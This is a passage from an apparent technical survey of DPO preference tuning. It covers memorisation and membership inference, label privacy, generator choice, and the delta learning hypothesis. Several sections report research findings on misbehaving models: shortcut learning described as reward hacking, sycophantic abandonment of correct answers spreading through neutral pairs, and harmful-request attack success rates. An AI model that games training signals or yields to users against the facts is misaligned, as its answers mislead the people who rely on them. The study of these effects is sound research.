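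A developer who picks the best of several checkpoints also needs fresh prompts for the final score, because the winning checkpoint's earlier score will be partly due to luck. Lambert and colleagues set aside benchmarks that they did not look at during development. In the reinforcement learning stage after DPO, they tested checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the best one, so frequent testing is practical for a well-equipped team.

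Even a perfect measure would leave a problem, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the end of a short one. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over three epochs, it is still at two thirds of its peak when the first epoch ends. The learning rate summed over the steps so far is then 1.7 times the total for a one-epoch run with the same peak and its own linear decay to zero. Someone who finds that the first epoch was best should therefore try a new run with a shorter schedule before settling on that checkpoint.

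Different abilities also peak at different times. In the Olmo 3 size sweep, chat scores had begun to fall while competition mathematics scores were still rising, so no stopping point would have given the best result on both. Stopping early also can't yield a better model than the best one the run produces. In Fu and Xue's experiments with 10% of labels swapped, ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 61.5% after the second round, whereas changing the reference model raised the third-round result to 68.4%.

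## Does preference tuning make a model memorise its data?

A model that fits even the wrong labels in its data, as Zephyr did, must have retained something about individual pairs. This could be the text of a response, the label on a pair, or only a trace that the pair was in the training set, and a model can retain one of these without the others. For example, DPO can fit a label by making the rejected response less likely, and the model may still be unable to write out either response.

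### How to test for each kind

| What the model retains | Test | Sign of memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Extraction: give the model part of a training example | It writes the missing part, or something very close |
| Label | Counterfactual memorisation: compare models trained with and without the pair | The models trained on the pair are surer of its label |
| Membership | Membership inference: score many pairs and guess which ones the developer used | Training pairs score higher than unused ones |

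A good guess can look like memory. A code model that closes an open bracket correctly need not have seen that line before, and a model that ranks a training pair correctly might have done so anyway. Counterfactual memorisation allows for this. It is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to its recorded label, minus the average for models that never saw the pair. Suppose a researcher trains many models on different subsets and gets these averages:

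| Pair | Trained on the pair | Never saw it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof preferred to gibberish | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Slightly better of two good summaries | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Wrong label | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The trained models favour the recorded label in every row, so training accuracy would not distinguish the three pairs. But the models hardly needed training on the proof pair to favour its label, while they could only have learned the wrong label by training on the pair that contains it.

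### Which labels do reward models memorise?

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied this measure to reward models trained on two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses by 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The English part of Community, the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, who each picked the best of four responses by a single model. For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 subsets, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They held out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn that person's tastes from the remaining pairs.

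They then drew a memorisation map, which plots each pair by its average probability when the models trained on it (horizontal) and when it was held out (vertical). Most pairs sit near the top right corner, where the models get the label right either way. Strongly memorised pairs, towards the bottom right, are rare.

Verhoeven and colleagues predicted each pair's memorisation score from features such as length, tone and the source of the responses, to find out what memorised pairs have in common. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models wrote the two responses. The reward models learned to favour certain generators and had to memorise pairs in which a favoured generator's response was rejected. They also had to memorise pairs in which the chosen response was a refusal or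 very short, because they otherwise favoured longer and more compliant answers. In Community, one group of less educated users stood out. Almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment, so the models had probably learned a pattern from how the dataset was collected.

The other strong predictor of memorisation was the size of the user's preference. Pairs with a large gap between the two ratings were the most memorised. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would generalise to easy pairs and memorise only difficult ones. That reading is open to doubt because, in PRISM, a larger gap hardly helped the models with unseen pairs, except at the extremes, so these pairs were easy for the raters but not for the models. The PRISM loss also used the ratings directly, which may have produced part of the pattern, but large preferences also predicted memorisation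 with the Community loss, which did not use the ratings directly.

These models trained for three epochs so that memorisation would be visible. Held-out accuracy was highest after the first epoch, and by the third it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models started on the same pairs again. A developer can look for the same drops in the loss curve of a DPO run.

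### What carries over to DPO

DPO fits the same kind of labels as a reward model, with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but uses $\beta m$ in place of the gap between two reward scores. We can therefore measure counterfactual memorisation in DPO by comparing the average $\sigma(\beta m)$ for a pair between models trained with it and models trained without it. DPO should also encourage shortcuts as reward modelling does, because if longer responses usually win, favouring length lowers the loss for any network trained to fit the labels.

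The amounts measured in reward models may not carry over to DPO. A reward model takes a finished response and outputs a number, so it can store a label without affecting what any language model writes. DPO can store a label only in the probabilities of responses, so each stored label changes the model's behaviour a little. The reward in DPO is also a sum over tokens, measured against a reference model, which may make some shortcuts easier to learn and others harder. Verhoeven and colleagues leave DPO to later work.

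### How much text comes back out

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested for memorisation using about 3,500 synthetic Python programs. They removed a line from each program and asked the model to fill it in. A line counted as memorised if the model reproduced it with an edit distance of at most 10%, but a control model that had never trained on the programs did not.

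| Use of the programs | Model | Lines memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1, 1.8 billion parameters | 17.6% |
| Reward model training, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.9% |
| IPO | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 18.2% |
| IPO | Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 19.5% |

Models trained directly on preferences memorised about as much text as models given ordinary fine-tuning, while those trained through a reward model memorised almost none. This makes sense because in RLHF the language model never trains on the text of the pairs, only on scores for its own responses. But the comparison involves different base models, and it tests IPO rather than DPO. IPO also gave very different results on a second set of programs, which contained invented file paths with people's names. Direct fine-tuning made the model reproduce the paths in half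 of its completions, whereas the IPO models memorised only 0.6% of these examples. Pappu and colleagues don't explain the contrast.

Text memorised before preference training can stay memorised afterwards. Of 319 lines that a model had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning. A passage that a DPO model copies may therefore come from the SFT stage, especially if SFT used the same chosen responses. DPO could reduce copying where it lowers the probability of the chosen responses.

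Later work suggests that rules based on edit distance miss many near-copies. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. They compared a million such outputs with the model's SFT data, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. One output repeated a training question almost exactly but changed the incorrect answer options. String matching gave it a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embeddings gave 0.99. They estimate that string matching undercounts extractable data at least tenfold. They had no control model, so some of the matches may be questions that any similar model would write. They also did not search for the 378,000 pairs from OLMo 2's DPO stage, so their result provides little evidence about how much memorisation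 DPO itself adds.

### Telling whether a pair was in the training set

It is easier to detect whether a preference pair was in the training data than to recover its text. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the detection method scores a randomly chosen training pair higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared models trained with DPO and with PPO. Their score takes the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, then subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's. It is a close relative of the margin, which DPO widens on exactly the pairs it trains on. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions and answers from Stack Exchange:

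| | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for whole pairs | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Average reward of the model's answers | −1.95 | −0.77 | −1.04 |

The DPO model's training pairs could be distinguished from other pairs almost perfectly, yet its answers scored much better than the SFT model's. On film reviews, where the model only had to write something positive, the AUROC for identifying training pairs was just 0.56. The model ranked over 90% of those pairs correctly within a fifth of an epoch, so it had learned a general rule, and training pairs were hard to tell from others.

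The 0.93 is probably near the high end for DPO, because Feng and colleagues trained adapters for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005, which is high even for adapters. They also conclude from a theoretical bound that smaller datasets leak more, but this support is thin because the bound never rises above the value for random guessing. With the paper's overfitting parameter at 0.5, the bound also barely changes beyond about 100 examples.

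Two 2026 studies used versions of this test. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared 1,000 training examples with 1,000 unused ones. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of any one example, did not sufficiently protect a DPO model. Training on artificial pairs, generated from the real ones with differential privacy, brought detection of the real examples close to chance. The other study examined whether developers can reduce memorisation by choosing different pairs.

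### Pairs that teach a model to withhold identifiers

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) mixed privacy pairs into ordinary DPO data. In each privacy pair, the rejected response reveals a made-up identifier and the chosen one does not. The base mix had 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs from the Anthropic data, and the full set of privacy pairs contained 100 different identifiers. Every run lasted 100 steps. Yang and colleagues then prompted the model with the beginning of each identifier and measured the average log-probability per token of the rest.

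The table shows their results for Gemma models with 270 million parameters (five seeds) and 2 billion parameters (three seeds). The AUROC columns are for the larger model.

| Privacy pairs | Log-probability, 270M | Log-probability, 2B | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, helpfulness | AUROC, harmlessness | AUROC, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | −7.3 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – |
| 269 | −9.5 | −11.8 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
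| 538 | −9.7 | −12.6 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 1,076 | −10.6 | −31.9 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Yang and colleagues read a lower log-probability as a weaker sign of memorisation. But the model in the top row never trained on the identifiers, so it could not have memorised them. The other models were trained on them only in rejected responses, which DPO makes less likely. A value of −31.9 is far below the roughly −12.5 that a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give. The model has learned to avoid these strings, and if it avoids them more than other identifiers of the same form, that is a kind of memorisation. Testing it on identifiers that appear in no training pair would show whether it does.

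The drop in overall AUROC is also misleading. Membership of the privacy pairs is close to undetectable, so adding more of them pulls the average towards 0.5. If their margins all lie above those of the other pairs, comparisons between a privacy pair and an ordinary one carry no information about membership and average 0.5. With that assumption, the AUROC for each source implies overall values of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.57 for the three mixes, close to the reported 0.61, 0.63 and 0.60. The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were as exposed with 1,076 privacy pairs as with none.

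The top row may be the most informative because the AUROC reached 0.80 after very little training. The test sets contained 83 to 100 training pairs per run, which suggests that each of the 100 steps used a single pair and that the model saw most pairs only once. Membership can therefore be clearly detectable without repeated epochs.

### Hiding the labels

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect the preference label, reasoning that prompts and responses are often public while a preference can reveal a person's views. Their method guarantees that swapping one label changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A pair's DPO gradient always lies along the line defined by $g_c-g_r$, and swapping the label changes only the gradient's size and direction along that line. Adding random noise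 along the line is therefore enough to hide the label.

With $\varepsilon=1$, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 63.6% of held-out Anthropic pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO. Randomly flipping labels to get the same protection gave 60.3%. The guarantee weakens with each epoch because $\varepsilon$ adds up. After three epochs, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ would grow from 2.7 to 20.

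The small loss of accuracy shows that a model can learn general preferences from a large dataset without retaining much about any one label. Limiting how much the model could memorise about each label brought no visible benefit in a one-epoch run, although the added noise could have hidden a small one.

### Does memorisation cause the loss of quality?

Developers tend to repeat small datasets during training, which encourages both memorisation and damage, but the two do not always occur together. Zephyr fitted its training labels and kept improving at chat, and the DPO model of Feng and colleagues wrote better answers than its SFT starting point while exposing nearly all its training pairs. In the reward models, memorisation was accompanied by a loss of two or three points in held-out accuracy, but the extra epochs also meant more training in total. The declines in the 2024 over-optimisation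 study began too early for repetition to be the cause, but memorisation could still be the cause if a model can retain something of an example after seeing it once.

More likely, both come from the same process. To fit a label that general rules don't predict, DPO has to widen that pair's margin, which shifts probability in ways the loss doesn't control. If so, the harm depends on how far training moves the model, and memorised labels matter mainly because fitting them keeps moving it further.

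An experiment could isolate memorisation by changing only whether the labels can be memorised. The researcher would take 1,000 pairs, label 200 of them by coin toss, and train for ten epochs. The coin-toss labels would stay fixed in one run and be tossed again before every epoch in the other. Both runs would use the same texts, the same number of steps and the same expected share of wrong labels. Repeating the runs with some pairs left out would test whether the model memorises only the fixed labels.

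The researcher should then compare answers to new prompts at checkpoints with equal KL divergence from the reference model, because fixed labels let margins grow while changing labels pull them back. If the model with fixed labels writes worse answers even at equal divergence, memorisation harms the answers in some way other than by increasing divergence. If its answers are worse only at the end of the run, memorisation harms them by moving the model further from the reference. If the answers are equally good at both points, memorising these labels accompanies the decline but doesn't cause it. Each run is short with so few pairs, so the researcher could run several seeds per condition. Rewording the responses before each epoch would similarly test the effect of memorising text.

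## Does it matter which models wrote the responses?

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can learn to favour certain generators. A model trained with DPO may likewise learn an author's habits as well as what makes a response good. A developer building a preference dataset therefore has to decide who should write each response in a pair. The main choice is between on-policy data, which the model being trained writes itself, and off-policy data, which comes from other models or people.

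### Responses that the data do not cover

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how one step of DPO changes a response's probability. They compare the response's true chance of beating its opponents in the data with the chance the model currently predicts. If a response wins 90% of its comparisons and the model predicts 70%, training pushes its probability up. The push grows with the difference between the two figures and with how often the response appears in the data, so a response that appears in no pair gets no push.

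Like the theorem by Fisch and colleagues, this result assumes that every response has its own parameter. Unseen responses can still gain or lose probability, because probabilities must add up to one. But they all change in the same proportion, so the loss cannot distinguish an excellent unseen answer from a terrible one. Training on off-policy data therefore does not correct bad habits that only the model being trained has, whereas on-policy data is likely to include examples of them.

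Real models use the same weights for every response, which weakens the argument. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the data. When they trained on many pairs, these side effects accumulated and many chosen responses became less likely.

They also replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best answers from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model, as scored by a reward model, and then trained that same model on the new pairs. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. A second round, with answers from the improved model, raised this to 58.6%. The second round also added training, so better samples may not explain the whole gain.

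In Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues compared fully off-policy pairs with pairs in which one response always came from the SFT model. Including the SFT model's responses raised the average score. But only 19,444 pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 7%, were labelled on-policy, and even in those, one of the two responses could come from a different model.

A small share of on-policy responses may be enough to improve results. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, mixed on-policy rejected responses into UltraFeedback data. With good chosen responses, a 10% share raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share gave 39.2, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points. With poor chosen responses, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was only about two points.

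These results fit the squeezing effect and Yan and colleagues' finding that their 13-billion-parameter model improved only when it had written the rejected responses itself. However, on-policy data does not guarantee good results, since Razin and colleagues' models still refused less often after training on it.

### What DPO learns from two sources

Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones independently from another, $\pi_r$. If a pair contains responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

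$$\frac{\pi_c(a\mid x)\,\pi_r(b\mid x)}{\pi_c(b\mid x)\,\pi_r(a\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly these odds for every pair, which requires $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to equal $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ up to a constant for each prompt. Pan and colleagues prove that the best model is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

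DPO amplifies whatever the source of the chosen responses does more often than the source of the rejected responses, whether that is reasoning correctly or using bullet points.

A small example shows how weak responses can help. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 70% of the time, the chosen source 50% and the rejected source 30%, with all correct answers treated as one response, all wrong answers as another, and beta set to 1. The reference model's odds of being correct are 7 to 3. Training multiplies them by the ratio of the chosen source's odds to the rejected source's odds, which is also 7/3. The new odds are 49 to 9, so the trained model is correct 84% of the time, although both sources are less accurate than the reference model. Exchanging the chosen and rejected sources would lower the trained model's accuracy to 50%.

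Pan and colleagues use the same formula to argue nearly the opposite, that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel and the optimal model equals the chosen source. But developers often set beta to about 0.1, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power. If the reference model is correct half the time and the chosen source 60% of the time, the optimal model is then correct 98% of the time. Training stops well short of that optimum, but the formula does not limit the model to the quality of its chosen responses.

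### The case for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues' experiments support their view better than the formula does. They scored several responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model, sorted them into five tiers, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model on pairs from different tiers. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, averaged over three seeds. The SFT model scored 12.7 before this training.

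| Tier of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected always the worst | Rejected varies, chosen always the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen responses added up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses made a difference of at most 2.9. The first change also widens the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the average gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

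They also tested DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses freshly sampled from the current model. On UltraFeedback it scored 37.6, against 35.8 for SFT on the chosen responses alone. In this set-up, the updates that make the sampled responses less likely largely cancel out, as they do in DITTO, so most of the training signal has to come from the chosen responses.

### The case for the quality gap

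Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a difference in quality between two responses can be enough for a model to learn from the pair, even if the model already writes better answers than the chosen one.

In their simplest test, "quality" was the number of bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond any example. That is useful if the responses differ in correctness, but here it produced far more headings than most people would want.

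They used this to develop a recipe that needs no judge. The larger of two related models writes every chosen response, and the smaller writes every rejected one. The next table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model, averaged over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
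| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | Many models, some with 70B or more | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of weak models worked as well as data that used much stronger generators and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. The same was true for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with data from the same two Qwen models and to 54.8 with its original data. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the Qwen response pairs, but relabelling the data with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

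Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as those of the model being trained. Two pairings left the model worse than before training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell in these runs, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing answers better than the model's own.

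They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher align with the true answer, where 1 is perfect. The useful part of the signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

The learning signal depends on the gap between the teachers rather than on how good either is, and it shrinks as the student improves. Learning succeeds if this signal outweighs the errors that the teachers' difference shares with the student. In a model with many dimensions, randomly chosen teachers rarely share many errors with the student, so moderate training helps, but longer training eventually fits the teachers' mistakes. The assumption that few errors are shared is less safe for language models, because they learn from much the same text.

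Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the test to reasoning by training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. Pairing unchecked answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model worked about as well as using DeepSeek-R1 answers that a verifier had sorted into right and wrong, even though DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made the Nemotron model worse. Using stronger generators for the chosen responses hardly changed the mathematics scores but improved results on science and code.

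In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues took all responses from a single model and built four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected responses. Training on each dataset raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. Lee and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But part of the gain may not depend on which response is preferred, and a run with random labels would show how much. In a similar control by Geng and colleagues, reversing the labels did make the model worse.

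### Do the two cases conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Both started from the same SFT model, and both found that widening an already adequate gap improves results little. They differ mainly in what they measured. With the gap held about equal, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 to 3.1 on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. Those tests carry much more weight in the 11-benchmark average. A reward model may also give its highest scores to the style of answer that a chat judge likes.

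The evidence conflicts on whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how well the student can perform. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, yet the student trained to prefer its answers reached 36.1, close to the best result of Pan and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with such a limit. The failure of the 72-billion-parameter model's responses also shows that good chosen responses do not guarantee a good result. The evidence favours using chosen responses at least as good as the student's own and rejected responses that are clearly worse. Beyond that point, better chosen responses seem to matter mostly for chat.

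### How a fixed pair of generators gives away the label

The delta recipe always takes the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that this lets the student learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of which response is better.

Take any yes-or-no feature of a response, such as whether it contains bullet points. Let the chosen generator show it with probability $p_c$ and the rejected generator with probability $p_r$, independently of each other. Now guess the label from this feature alone. If only one response has the feature, guess that it is the chosen one, and otherwise toss a coin. The share of correct guesses is

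$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r).$$

If the rejected generator shows the feature more often, the opposite guess works, so in general the accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|$.

For example, the model that wrote the chosen responses might use bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that wrote the rejected responses in 20%. Only the chosen response would then have bullet points in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 4%. In the remaining 32%, both or neither would have them. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses at random in ties, would identify the chosen response in 64% + 16% = 80% of pairs without using any other information about the responses. Three independent features with the same frequencies would together identify it in 94% of pairs.

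More pairs from the same generators do not remove this bias. Random labelling errors partly cancel as a dataset grows, but the difference between 80% and 20% comes from the two generators. The feature still predicts about 80% of the labels with 1,000 pairs or a million, and a larger dataset only makes the evidence for the shortcut more consistent. If the two sources differed only in their use of bullet points, the formula for the DPO optimum implies that a student that initially used them half the time would end up using them 94% of the time with beta at 1, and more often with a smaller beta.

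An overall average can also hide the problem. One generator might use more bullet points than the other in mathematics and fewer in coding, giving the two similar averages across the whole dataset. The student can still learn a different shortcut for each subject, because it can distinguish mathematics prompts from coding prompts.

Drawing both responses from a pool of models weakens the link between style and preference, because a model that often uses bullet points writes some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones. If style is unrelated to quality and the judge considers only quality, guessing the chosen response from style alone is 50% accurate. If better models also tend to write longer answers, some of the link remains.

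The argument proves that a shortcut exists, but not that it is harmful. The same formula applies to correctness, so a generator that is right more often than the other also gives the student a useful signal. Whether the student improves depends on how much of the difference between the generators is in quality rather than in traits unrelated to it.

### Single pairs against a pool

Curci and colleagues measured the effect using the preference dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but generated new responses with five fixed pairs of models. Each training run lasted 1,000 steps with 128 preference pairs per batch. The table gives changes in percentage points for the OLMo 2 SFT model, which averaged 38.75% before DPO.

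| Source of the responses | Instruction-following (IFEval) | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | +0.24 | +1.10 | −0.80 | +1.29 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | +1.08 | +1.59 | −1.20 | +1.21 | +0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | −1.32 | −0.37 | −1.40 | −0.45 | −0.88 |
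| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | −1.08 | −0.37 | −1.60 | +0.91 | −0.53 |
| Average of the five pairs | −0.31 | +0.34 | −1.12 | +0.50 | −0.14 |

The results were similar for six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The original data improved all of them, by 0.5 to 3.8 points on average, while data from the smaller Qwen3 pair made three of them worse and improved the others by less.

During training, the models' ranking accuracy was about 27% higher on the single-pair data than on the original data, and their margins were larger, but their benchmark scores were no better. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking. The result is consistent with the models learning a shortcut, although a judge's less predictable labels would also make the original data harder to fit.

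The responses contain shortcuts. The longer response was chosen in 55% of the original pairs, but in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs. Length does not fully explain the lower average, because the OLMo 2 pairs also lowered it despite showing little length bias. However, for one OLMo 2 model pair, a simple classifier using only formatting features of the mathematics answers separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 0.83. For another pair of models, it separated them perfectly.

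The single-pair runs were also unusually sensitive to the learning rate. A rate of 0.000001 often severely damaged the model, so the researchers extended their search down to 0.00000001. This made the comparison fairer, but a model hardly changes at the lowest rates, which may be why so many of the single-pair results are close to zero.

### How much do extra generators help?

The original data has more generators than the single pairs and, unlike them, a judge. To isolate the effect of the generators, Curci and colleagues built datasets without a judge from larger pools of models. One pool reused the seven models that had served as larger or smaller partners in most of the earlier pairs. The other had nine models in three tiers of ability, and the chosen response always came from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

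| Trained model | Average single pair | Best single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5, 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral, 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Data from nine generators beat the average single pair on three of the four models, mostly by improving instruction-following. But it closed at most two fifths of the gap to the original data, so the judge, or the way it selects from several responses, probably accounts for much of the rest. The nine-generator set also used different models from the earlier pairs, so its gains may not come only from having more generators. The seven-generator set changed fewer things, and its advantage over the average pair was only about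 0.2 points across the four models.

The best single pair beat nine generators on two of the models, and on Mistral it also beat the original data. A fixed pair therefore does not always fail, although a developer could not have known in advance which pair would be best.

### Why delta learning still works for some models

The successful runs at 7 and 8 billion parameters also used responses from fixed pairs of models, which must have had distinctive patterns. Predictable patterns in a model's responses are therefore not enough to make training fail.

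Several differences could explain the opposite results. Geng and colleagues trained SFT checkpoints and used Qwen 2.5 generators of similar size. Curci and colleagues trained released chat models, apart from the OLMo 2 SFT model. The three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained no more than 1.8 points even from the original data, so they had little room to improve. The OLMo 2 model had room, but it is much smaller than the checkpoints on which delta learning succeeded. No experiment has trained the same checkpoint on both groups' data, so the student, the generators and the benchmarks all remain possible causes.

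Olmo 3 is the most prominent success with a single pair of models. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they used one pair for the reasoning models partly out of necessity, because few open models show their reasoning and a diverse pool was hard to assemble. They filtered the chosen responses for problems but not the rejected ones, since a faulty rejected response can provide a useful contrast. For the direct-answer models, they combined single-pair data with judged responses from a pool of models and found that each kind of data had benefits the other lacked.

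### A trait that spreads through neutral pairs

The same Olmo 3 data also passed on a fault that ordinary benchmarks would miss. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions and replied to each correct answer with one of 11 objections, such as telling the model to acknowledge its mistake.

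The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. About half of its DPO data paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, and most of the rest used responses from a pool of 23 models, judged by a GPT model. When trained on only the Qwen3 half, the model gave in 35% of the time. Training on only the judged half raised the rate by less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

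Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so the formula for the DPO optimum predicts that a student trained to prefer the 32B model's responses will give in more often. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered the student's rate of giving in to 0.6%. Across 15 other models trained on different pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate much less than DPO did, which also suggests that the contrast between the two generators matters.

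The data contain no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn, and just 11 conversations involve a user correcting a fact. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged made little difference. The trait seems to be spread across many ordinary responses, so a developer who inspects or filters individual pairs is unlikely to catch it. Testing the generating models for it before using them would be more informative.

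The generators mattered in the same way for the Tulu 3 SFT model. Training on its original DPO data, which came from a judged pool, slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave in. When Blank and colleagues rewrote the responses with the two Qwen3 models, the rate more than doubled.

### When data from several models makes a model less safe

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that models became safest when they trained only on their own responses, rather than on a mix of responses from different models.

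They gave six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT on general and safety data. For DPO, they took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and varied which models wrote the responses. They sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the maximum score for harmfulness. On a second measure, any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success.

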